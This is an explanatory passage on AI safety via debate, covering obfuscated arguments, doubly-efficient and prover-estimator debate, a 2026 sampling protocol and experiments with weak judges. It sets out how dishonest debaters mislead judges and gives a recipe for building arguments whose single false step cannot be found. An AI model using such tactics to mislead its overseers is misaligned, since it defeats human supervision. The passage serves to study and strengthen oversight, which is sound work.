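Finally, both parties need the full trace of the calculation, or enough of it to recompute the rest. In each of the 40 rounds, an honest company can then compute the correct state and check its opponent's hash against it. A debater often has no such record, so it may rightly doubt a conclusion without knowing which supporting claim to challenge.

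## Arguments whose error neither debater can find

A debater can know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the false step behind it. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had people play the AI debaters to look for rules under which the honest side reliably wins. They found fixes for most of the tricks that dishonest debaters used, but not for this problem.

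### Physics puzzles before lay judges

The debaters knew a good deal of physics and the judges knew little, a gap meant to represent the one between a capable AI and its supervisor. Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

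The first debates, in which the two sides exchanged short free-form messages, fell well short of this, even when the judges were clever, motivated and willing to spend about an hour. In one debate the honest side asked what would happen if the ice in an iceberg varied in density. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a question of his own. Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to break the problem down. They could pick a misleading framework and fill it with claims that were individually true, and the honest side spent the debate attacking that case instead of making its own.

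*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the rules that came out of this work. The researchers recruited judges online and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The table lists the main tricks and the rule they introduced against each.

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
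| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Both sides list separate claims and objections, and the next round deals with only one of them |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support as a whole |
| Changed the meaning of a word between rounds | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that has not seen the later rounds |
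| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstated its certainty | The score depends on how accurate each side's probabilities are |

The last rule was needed because a simple win-or-lose verdict rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent, his figure looks better than the honest one 98 times out of 100.

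The payment rule works because an honest debater who knows where the error is can pay a few times to reach it, win, and recover the payments. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps paying and never finds an error. But the rule does not help an honest debater who doesn't know where the error is.

Barnes had already been in that position in 2019, when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it moves faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. She was fairly sure this argument contained a mistake, but she could not find it.

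A judge might prefer the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler. But she would then be weighing two complete arguments in a subject she does not understand, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### A hundred steps and one error

Barnes and Christiano call such an argument "obfuscated". Both debaters know that its conclusion is false. It fails because a few of its steps are false, but neither debater knows which ones, and it has too many steps to search.

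Suppose Alice argues for a wrong answer in 100 steps. The conclusion needs all 100, and exactly one is false. Bob knows that she is wrong but doesn't know where, so he challenges a step at random. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge finds that the step is correct, and Alice wins. For a 90 percent chance of catching the error, the judge would have to check 90 steps. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help. If Alice groups her steps into two sets of 50, Bob has to guess which set contains the error, and then guess again at each later split. His chance of ending at the false step is still 1 in 100.

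If the judge instead ruled against Alice whenever Bob insisted that there was an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

| | Alice's argument has one false step | Alice's argument is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's position | All 100 steps hold | All 100 steps hold |
| Bob's position | One step is false, but he can't tell which | One step is false, but he can't tell which |
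| A step checked at random | Correct 99 times in 100 | Always correct |

The judge sees almost the same debate in both columns. When nobody finds an error, a rule that favours Alice lets her win in the first column, where she is lying, and a rule that favours Bob lets him win in the second, where he is lying. Courts settle a similar problem with the burden of proof, but that only decides which side loses when evidence is missing.

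Asking for probabilities doesn't separate the two columns. Bob might say that each step is 99 percent likely to hold. If his doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 steps hold is only 37 percent, so the judge has to decide whether each step is 99 percent certain or completely certain. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions. Two of these arguments already had around 30 claims when they were less than half written. On the most detailed claims, the two sides' probabilities never differed by more than about 100 percent against 96. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

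The difficulty arises because the conclusion depends on every step. If the conclusion failed only when at least 30 of the 100 steps were false, checking ten steps at random would expose a false argument about 98 percent of the time.

### How to build one

Alice can defend a wrong answer without knowing where her error is. She picks a subclaim that would support her answer, sounds like something an honest debater might say, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it. One of these two claims must be false, but she may not know which. She defends each claim in the same way, so the number of claims grows with every round.

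Barnes and Christiano give an exact version of such an argument in formal logic, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A, B and C be unrelated statements that both debaters think are 50 percent likely. Alice first claims "A" and "if A then F". She then uses B to split the first claim in two and C to split the second. The four claims together imply F, and exactly one of them is false.

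| What is actually true | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B then A) then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C then (if A then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C then (if A then F)) then (if A then F) |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob can do no better than guess. Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and a random challenge finds the false one less than 1 percent of the time.

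*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) develops an example from arithmetic. Alice says that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large secret primes. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong, because a computer can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For instance, if an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so we can tell that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5.

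No ordinary computer can find the factors of a very large number in a reasonable time. Alice therefore divides the possible factors into, say, 1,000 intervals and claims of each one that it contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false. Alice can make them all without searching any interval, but Bob would have to search the intervals to find out which claims are false.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but doubt that this one would defeat a real debate. Bob can offer his own proof, which rests on a short argument that the test for primes works. A judge could reasonably expect an error in a short argument to be easy to find, and a factor to be hard to find even if one existed. Alice's failure to find an error is then stronger evidence than Bob's failure to find a factor.

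### Whether a judge could recognise one

Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics arguments because they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest ones. Nobody would reach the conclusion of an obfuscated argument by reasoning the way it does, but that is often true of honest arguments too. An expert may solve a problem with a trick or a hunch and then have to give a lay judge a much longer argument instead. That argument can also fail if one of its many claims is false.

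A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The research team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but noted that a debater may be right to distrust an argument and still have nothing to show the judge. For example, a physicist who has worked on many similar problems may distrust an argument because she feels that its approach will get messy.

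There is little experimental evidence on such arguments. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct them for every physics question they had studied, but had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown that the trick works. They had written several of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could produce more. She also said that arguments about mechanics sometimes looked suspicious to her, but that she would not know what to look for in quantum physics. The logic and factoring examples prove that obfuscated arguments exist, but it is still not known how often a debater could get away with one in ordinary language.

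### What perfect play leaves out

The theorem that debate can settle any question in PSPACE avoids this problem because its debaters have unlimited computing power. With that much power, Bob would factor Alice's number, name the right interval, and so identify which of her 100 steps was false.

The bookkeepers' search shows how much the halving method depends on this. Suppose Ruth and Owen are counting how many of 1,024 receipts lack a signature. Both know that the true number is 300, and both can check a single receipt, but they can only estimate the number in any batch between those sizes. Ruth claims 308. When the judge asks for the two halves, Ruth adjusts her estimates so that each half includes about four of the eight extra receipts. Owen's estimates are too rough to reveal this, so he has to guess which half to dispute. If the search continues this way down to a single receipt, Owen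 wins only if it is one of the roughly eight that Ruth has misreported. His chance of winning is about 1 in 128, even though he knew from the start that her total was wrong. Barnes and colleagues give a general version of this example.

Irving and colleagues knew that perfect play could be impossible for any real debater. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest person can often create such a situation on purpose in an ordinary argument. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA. For these questions, a randomized polynomial-time program can check a written proof of "yes" with a small chance of error. MA is closely related to NP and probably much smaller than PSPACE. So a polynomial-time Bob may save the judge a lot of reading, but he cannot help her trust an argument that is too long for Alice to write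 down.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues started from this limit in their 2023 paper and asked what debate can guarantee when the honest debater has only ordinary computing power. They call their answer doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge far less. The honest debater must be able to win under these conditions even against an opponent with unlimited time.

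In the model, an AI follows instructions that take *T* steps. Some steps are mechanical and others need a human judgment. The debaters have learned to predict how people would answer, so they can work through the instructions without asking anyone. Only the judge asks real people, and each question counts as one query.

The debate uses cross-examination, as in the million-gate circuit example, but with human answers added. Alice writes out every step she took, including her prediction of each human answer, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it needs human judgment, and so makes at most one query however large *T* is. If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can find a wrong step by doing the work himself, which takes him little longer than it took her.

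Suppose an AI drafts a contract with 5,000 clauses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every clause matters. Developers could not afford to have a lawyer read the entire contract each time they rewarded or corrected the AI during training. In a doubly-efficient debate, the lawyer would read only the clause that Bob disputed. After training, the developers would keep running the debate without a human and accept Alice's work unless Bob named a mistake.

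The second debater is essential. Older theorems show that a single prover can convince a weak judge of the answer to any PSPACE question, but their proofs depend on rewriting the steps of the computation as algebra. Nobody can do that with a human judgment, which is a black box in the model, and the theorems don't hold in general when the computation includes black boxes. A competing debater makes up for this because he can find the wrong step himself.

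Bob would also win the debate about the 100 steps under these rules. He can predict how a person would judge each step, so he checks all 100 and names the false one. In the factoring example, "no factor here" would not count as a step, because no person could judge it directly. Alice would have to write out the divisions supporting it, and for a 617-digit number there could be around 10^308 of them. Doubly-efficient debate therefore excludes obfuscated arguments instead of giving Bob a way to refute them.

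### When people give different answers

The rules above assume that a question to a human has one fixed answer, but people might disagree about whether a particular study in the caffeine review is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have a second version, in which Alice states how likely a person is to say yes to each question.

Alice and Bob then draw an answer at random, using her stated probability. Each chooses a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Alice chooses 0.7 and Bob chooses 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. If Alice had put the chance of a yes at 75 percent, any result up to 0.75 counts as yes, so they record a yes and continue. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result. This solves a problem with the 2018 proposal, in which Alice could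 report 1,000 heads from 1,000 coin tosses without making any one mistake that Bob could name.

Bob can stop the debate at any step by claiming that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people the question and compares their answers with her probability.

No poll is exact, so Alice can misstate each probability slightly without being caught, and over a long argument these small errors can add up. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition that limits how sensitive the final answer is to these errors. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most some amount always changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* times that amount.

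For example, suppose a conclusion requires a yes to each of 100 questions. If the chance of a yes drops from 100 to 99 percent on every question, the chance that the conclusion holds drops from 100 to 37 percent. A one-point change on each question changes the result by 63 points, so *K* must be more than 63. If the procedure instead picks one of the 100 questions at random and returns the answer, the chance of a yes drops by only one point, and *K* only has to be slightly more than 1.

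The number of human judgments grows with *K*². Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the method saves work only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*, so with 100 steps, *K* would have to be well below 10. The conclusion that needs 100 yeses fails this test, and it has the same all-or-nothing form that made the obfuscated argument hard to judge.

When *K* stays the same as arguments get longer, so does the number of human judgments, but that number may still be large. With the figures in the paper's protocol, settling one disputed probability takes about 20 million answers even when *K* is 1, because the judge has to detect errors of about one part in 600. Mathematicians often choose generous figures to keep a proof simple, so 20 million is probably far more than necessary, but any poll that precise would still need hundreds of thousands of answers. Under the theorem, the honest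 side also wins only 60 percent of the time, so the judge would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result to be more certain.

Random disagreement is also easier to handle than a shared mistake. If most people would miss a flaw in a study, the protocol treats their answer as correct, and Bob loses if he points the flaw out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results can hold when the judge is wrong about some questions.

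### When the argument is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. The human needs to read very little of it, but both debaters need time to go through all of it. For some of the questions people most need help with, writing out and going through such an argument may be impossible, even though the AI finds the answer quickly.

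A model may have learned a shortcut that is reliable because it worked on millions of training examples. In the interview with Filan, Barnes considers how a debater could defend such a shortcut. It could state how well the shortcut did on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to dispute one of the figures. But neither debater would remember the data in that detail, so neither could tell which half to examine. A written defence would have to go through the examples one by one. Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can be justifiably confident of many answers they could not prove to a lay person step by step in a reasonable time.

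One reply relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, a conjecture that a simple model computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the conjecture is true, and people and AI systems both perform computations, the human-readable version of an AI's reasoning should be only polynomially longer. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that *n*^100 is also a polynomial, and at that rate ten steps of AI reasoning would become 10^100 steps for a human.

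The natural remedy is to expand only the part of the argument that Bob disputes. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps that only an AI can follow, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a human can check. The full version has a million steps. If Alice instead writes her 1,000 steps and expands only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000. With more levels, the savings become much larger.

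This fails because it allows obfuscated arguments again. Alice can include AI-level steps whose truth neither debater knows, such as the claims about intervals in the factoring example. Bob then cannot tell which step to have expanded. To be sure of finding the error, he would need all 1,000 expansions, which brings the total back to a million steps.

The same post describes a way for Bob to expose Alice's bluff. He could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims to know and gets it wrong. If she admits that she doesn't know, that suggests she was also guessing about the original number. But an honest Alice might know the original answer and not the answer to Bob's question, so the test requires the two questions to be equally hard. One of the researchers, replying to a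 reader who raised a similar point, said that they did not know how to express that requirement in a useful form.

Bob also can't always make up a question to which he knows the answer. Some puzzles are based on a hash, the short fingerprint used in disputes over computer calculations. If a puzzle asks for data with a given fingerprint, Bob can choose the data first and compute the fingerprint to use in the question. But other puzzles supply part of the data and require the fingerprint to equal a fixed value. Making one of these with a known solution is as hard for Bob as solving one, because he can't work backwards from the fixed value.

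In May 2025, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needed before developers could use it to show that a system was safe. A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offered a partial solution, for arguments whose conclusions do not depend on every step being right.

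## Debates restricted to arguments that tolerate small errors

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to name its false step, and he doesn't know which one it is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025) makes his task easier. He only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

### How prover-estimator debate works

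*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about the paper, describes a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. In each round but the last, Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability, which can depend on whether earlier subclaims are true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the claim they have reached is true.

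Bob loses points if his probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the one he gave for the claim above them, or if his final probability doesn't fit the human's answer. Alice gains points only if she predicted the direction of his error, and she loses points if she predicted the opposite direction. The points at stake grow each round by a fixed factor called the reward ratio. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, so she benefits from honesty even if Bob makes no mistakes.

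Suppose Alice correctly claims that a new timetable improved attendance at a school. She offers three true pieces of evidence, and the claim holds if at least two of them are true. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 20 percent. If he then rates each piece of evidence at 90 percent and treats them as independent, the claim's probability is 97 percent, which contradicts his first figure. Alice said that figure was too low, so she is rewarded. To stay consistent, Bob would have to rate each piece at about 29 percent. He would then lose in the next round if the human judge confirmed the piece Alice picked, because he would be wrong by 71 percentage points at a higher stake. With a reward ratio of 10, Alice would gain 7.1 times the most she could have lost in the previous round.

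Suppose Alice is lying and uses the obfuscated argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. Bob assigns the conclusion a probability of zero and the first step 99 percent. He assigns the second step 98/99 if the first is true, the third 97/98 if the first two are true, and so on, down to zero for the last step if the other 99 are all true. These probabilities multiply to zero, so they are consistent with his estimate for the conclusion.

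Alice cannot gain points from them on average. If she picks the first step and says 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. Saying it is too high also averages zero.

The general proof works in the same way. Bob's probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as Alice cannot tell them apart from the truth. For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with moderately more computing power can produce such probabilities. The proof constructs him by repeatedly finding a way for Alice to beat his estimates and adjusting them to remove it. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the right answers, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but leaves finding him to training. Alice also has to keep her lists short, because the bound on Bob's computing needs quadruples with every extra subclaim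 in a round, and ten subclaims multiply it by about a million.

### What stability is for

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only small changes in the probability of the claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an argument in which someone who assigns each subclaim a probability of 90 percent should assign the claim, say, 95 percent. The 100-step argument is very unstable, since Bob moved its conclusion from certain to impossible by taking one percentage point off each step.

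Soundness does not require stability, since Bob's estimates stopped Alice from gaining anything even though her argument was unstable. Completeness does require it, because a dishonest Bob can give exactly the same estimates when all 100 steps are true. He is then wrong by 100 points about the conclusion but by only one point about the first step, so an honest Alice gains very little by pursuing that step. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If developers train on questions that have only unstable arguments, Alice learns not to expect a reward for lying, but she may not learn that telling the truth is rewarded.

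A higher reward ratio magnifies small errors, so the protocol can handle less stable arguments. It also makes the rewards for early rounds very small. With a ratio of 100, the reward three rounds before the end is a millionth of the final one.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment at the bottom of it. The stable version takes a majority vote among those pieces, a method John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Someone still has to know that the evidence is independent. Three studies of the timetable might all use the same faulty attendance register, and asking a judge about each study separately would not reveal this. Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim in her argument, which rules out the claims about intervals in the factoring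 example.

The guarantee is an average over many questions. The scoring gives Alice a reason to answer all but a small fraction of them correctly, but the judge may not be able to tell who is right on any particular question. The guarantee also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds with the best reply he can find. Because his reply may differ for each strategy she could choose, the designers recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

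### Whether it answers obfuscated arguments

Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods of this kind, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked why. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that the problem affected only completeness, but that the paper should still be significant news to most people who had heard of the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The task she had set in 2020 was to tell certain honest arguments apart from dishonest ones that look the same, and she did not think the protocol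 did this for her original examples.

Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the post says that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes was right about the limits of the result, since the two versions of the 100-step argument still earn Alice the same payoff. But the result does improve on ignoring suspicious arguments, because the scoring removes the reward for lying without anyone having to decide which arguments are suspicious.

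Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice. She thought her own recipe for building them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. They would know where to look in a proof that the standard test for primes works, because they understand the mathematics well enough to check a proposed step quickly, but they would not know which intervals to check in the factoring example.

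Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes read the paper's definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims, which excludes any argument where errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Pfau proposed testing less clear-cut cases with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau could not say what would count as independent evidence for that.

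Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked about debate in general, and what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar models with the same knowledge, and that it fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob or very different from him. Letting Bob read Alice's reasoning would help keep them evenly matched.

Charlie Steiner asked about systematic human bias. If people always rate pleasant-sounding claims as probable, Alice, who writes the subclaims, could word them to make the human's answers inconsistent. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the human or for contradicting himself. Irving called this a big issue. Even if a judge could examine every branch of the argument, a shared human bias might give the wrong answer, and a protocol that examines fewer branches has the same problem. He was particularly worried about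 organisations that plan to use such methods to supervise AI systems doing safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

### The 2026 protocol

In 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol with simpler rules and stronger guarantees. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. Applying the combining rule to her answers must give the answer she is defending. If the result is too sensitive to wrong answers, Bob demonstrates this and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the combining rule and her answers, and that subclaim becomes the claim for the next level. At the last level, a human judges the chosen subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

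Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the AI agent that carries out a social science project. Alice defends the agent's paper, which relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a false one.

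If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false answer is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets Bob win by pointing this out, even if exactly 50 papers do support the assumption. An honest Alice therefore needs more than a bare majority. Suppose the rules require that, if the majority claim were false, Bob would have at least a one in four chance of finding a false answer by checking one of the papers she counted at random. Alice could then defend a majority of 66 but not one of 65.

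For this, Bob only has to understand how the answers combine, not statistics. He works more like an auditor who draws receipts from a box than like the Bob of the original proposal, who looks for Alice's weakest point.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho), to set the limit and Bob's probabilities for any combining rule. Suppose each of Alice's answers has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and an adversary decides which errors occur together. Then ρ is the highest chance of a wrong conclusion, in percent, that the adversary can create. If the conclusion needs all of 50 steps, the adversary keeps any two errors from coinciding, and the chance is 50 percent, so ρ is 50. If it rests on 66 papers out of 99, the adversary has to make 17 errors coincide to overturn it, which lowers ρ to 66/17, or about 3.9.

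| Alice's position | Wrong answers that would reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim; a majority is enough | 50 | 1.98 |
| Two thirds of a very large number of papers support it; a majority is enough | A sixth of all the papers | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it; a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| All *n* steps hold, and the claim needs every one | 1 | *n* |
| The claim needs every step, and one named step fails | 1, and it must be the named step | 1 |

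The last two rows use the same combining rule. A long chain of reasoning is maximally sensitive to errors when Alice defends it, but if she attacks it by naming a wrong step, Bob knows exactly which answer to examine.

The exact definition of ρ is a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a total under constraints that only add up quantities. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them reverses the conclusion. There are two ways to calculate ρ, and a standard theorem guarantees that they give the same value.

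| | What receives a weight | Constraint | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | Each sensitive set *B* gets a weight *w*(*B*) of at least 0 | For each subclaim, the weights of the sets that contain it add up to at most 1 | Make the sum of all *w*(*B*) as large as possible |
| Second program (the dual) | Each subclaim *i* gets a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0 | In each sensitive set, the weights of the subclaims add up to at least 1 | Make the sum of all *t*(*i*) as small as possible |

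Bob uses the second program and picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ. Suppose Alice says that a will is valid because the signature is genuine and all three witnesses are truthful, and the rule requires a genuine signature and at least two truthful witnesses. The sensitive sets are those that contain the signature or at least two witnesses. The smallest weights that satisfy the constraint are 1 for the signature and 1/2 for each witness, so ρ is 2.5. Bob examines the signature 40 percent of the time and each witness 20 percent of the time. He has a 40 percent chance of catching a lie whether the signature is forged or two witnesses are lying. If he picked all four subclaims with equal probability, he would catch a forged signature only 25 percent of the time.

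Such a program can have a separate constraint for almost every combination of subclaims, and 99 subclaims have about 10^30 combinations. Bob can avoid this for a majority vote because all the papers Alice counts as supporting the claim play the same role and get the same weight. He might not be able to handle a complicated combining rule with many subclaims.

### Why sampling catches lies

If Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, some of her answers to its subclaims must be wrong too, because the combining rule turns correct answers into a correct answer. Her wrong answers form a sensitive set, since reversing exactly those answers would make them all correct and change the conclusion. The weights in any sensitive set add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to ρ, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

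The same reasoning applies at each level. If there are *d* levels and ρ never exceeds the limit, a lie at the top leads, with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, to a false answer at the bottom, where the human catches it. An honest Alice gives no wrong answers, so she wins every time. But she has to find an argument within the limit at each level and know the answer to every subclaim.

Unlike the earlier result, this one holds for each question separately. It also gives each side a dominant strategy, meaning one that works whatever the other side does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. Li and colleagues say training is much more stable and practical when such strategies exist.

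Suppose every claim has 99 subclaims, ρ is at most 4 and there are three levels. The full argument ends in 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, final subclaims. The chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. The chance of missing the lie in all of *N* runs is at most (63/64)^*N*, so about 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, give a 95 percent chance of exposing it.

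| Levels | Final subclaims in the full argument | Largest value of ρ^*d* | Runs for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | About 190 |
| 5 | About 9.5 billion | 1,024 | About 3,070 |

Raising the limit on ρ to 10 would let Alice defend a majority of 55 out of 99, but three levels would then need about 3,000 runs.

These figures assume that the human judge never makes a mistake, so one loss in 190 runs proves that Alice was wrong. If the judge gets each answer wrong 1 percent of the time, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 190 runs about 85 percent of the time, so the judge would have to count losses instead. In the worst case, a liar would lose about 2.5 percent of runs and an honest Alice 1 percent, and telling them apart reliably would take several hundred runs. With more levels, the gap between these rates shrinks quickly.

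### Why no protocol of this kind does much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of queries cannot fall much further. If ρ is at least some value at every point in the argument, any method that gets the right answer with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* queries, using that value for ρ. In the three-level example, a method that is right 95 percent of the time would need at least 58 queries, so the protocol's 190 is within a factor of about three.

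Even if a checker reads Alice's whole argument, gets help from an honest Bob and can ask Alice anything, it can miss a decisive error. However the checker spreads *m* queries over the final subclaims, there is some sensitive set of them that it examines with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. Reversing the true answers in that set reverses the right conclusion, but the checker usually sees no difference.

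A query here is any use of human judgment, including Bob's prediction of what a human would say. The bound is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which a human answers only one question and Bob makes the other queries as he checks every step. Checking 970,299 final subclaims this way might be practical for a fast AI system, and it would spare the human about 190 judgments. Checking 9.5 billion would be much harder, which makes the new protocol more attractive even though it requires more judgments from the human.

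The proof treats human judgment as a black box, as earlier theories of debate do. It also requires the final subclaims to involve different questions. If the same question came up in 100 steps, a single query would settle them all.

### Long deductions and possible ways past the limit

A deduction of 1,024 steps that needs every step has a ρ of 1,024. Splitting it repeatedly into halves doesn't help, because each claim then has two subclaims and a ρ of 2, but over ten levels these multiply to 2^10, which is again 1,024. A 95 percent chance of catching one false step would take about 3,070 runs, three times as many judgments as reading the whole deduction.

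Extra evidence for each step doesn't help here either. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 steps, and each step needs a majority of 99 pieces of evidence. Just 50 wrong pieces out of the 9,900 are enough to make the conclusion false if they all concern the same step, so ρ is 9,900/50, or 198, compared with 100 without the extra evidence. Von Neumann's voting method protects against independent errors, but ρ measures the worst case, in which errors can coincide.

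The restriction therefore excludes much of mathematics and programming when a proof or program is too long for Bob to go through. It suits subjects in which many separate findings support a conclusion. Li and colleagues see this as a natural requirement for questions that need human judgment, because people should distrust an argument that relies on a long series of fuzzy judgments and fails if any of them is wrong. This is sensible advice for a literature review but less helpful for a contract or a safety-critical program, where a single bad clause or line can do damage that no amount of other evidence makes up for.

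They suggest two ways past the limit. One is to make more use of Bob, who in theory can solve the same problems as Alice but in this protocol only samples. He might be able to exploit the limits on what she can compute, though they don't say how.

The other is to give up the black box, so that a judge could use the algebraic methods behind the older single-prover theorems. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, since it would require something like the code for a person's opinions, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption might be enough. They cite a 2026 paper by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that uses a single AI and no opponent. Their method works if the result can survive errors in a small fraction of the judgments, which is a special case of low sensitivity, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. Developers do have the code of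 the neural networks they train to predict human ratings, and could try such methods on them, but any guarantee would cover the network's predictions and not what people think.

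## Experiments with human and AI judges

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol ends with a person judging one small claim. Its guarantee, like those of the other theorems about debate, means little if the judge is often wrong. Since 2023 researchers have tested weak judges in debates between language models, but nearly always on a different task, in which the judge reads a short exchange about a whole answer and decides whether the answer is right.

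The early studies gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges did better than under consultancy, a baseline in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, but with GPT-4 debaters, debate did not improve on consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported gains with AI debaters in the same hidden-story setting, and human judges outperformed AI judges under every set of rules. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains had probably come from debaters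 quoting passages the judge needed rather than from better reasoning.

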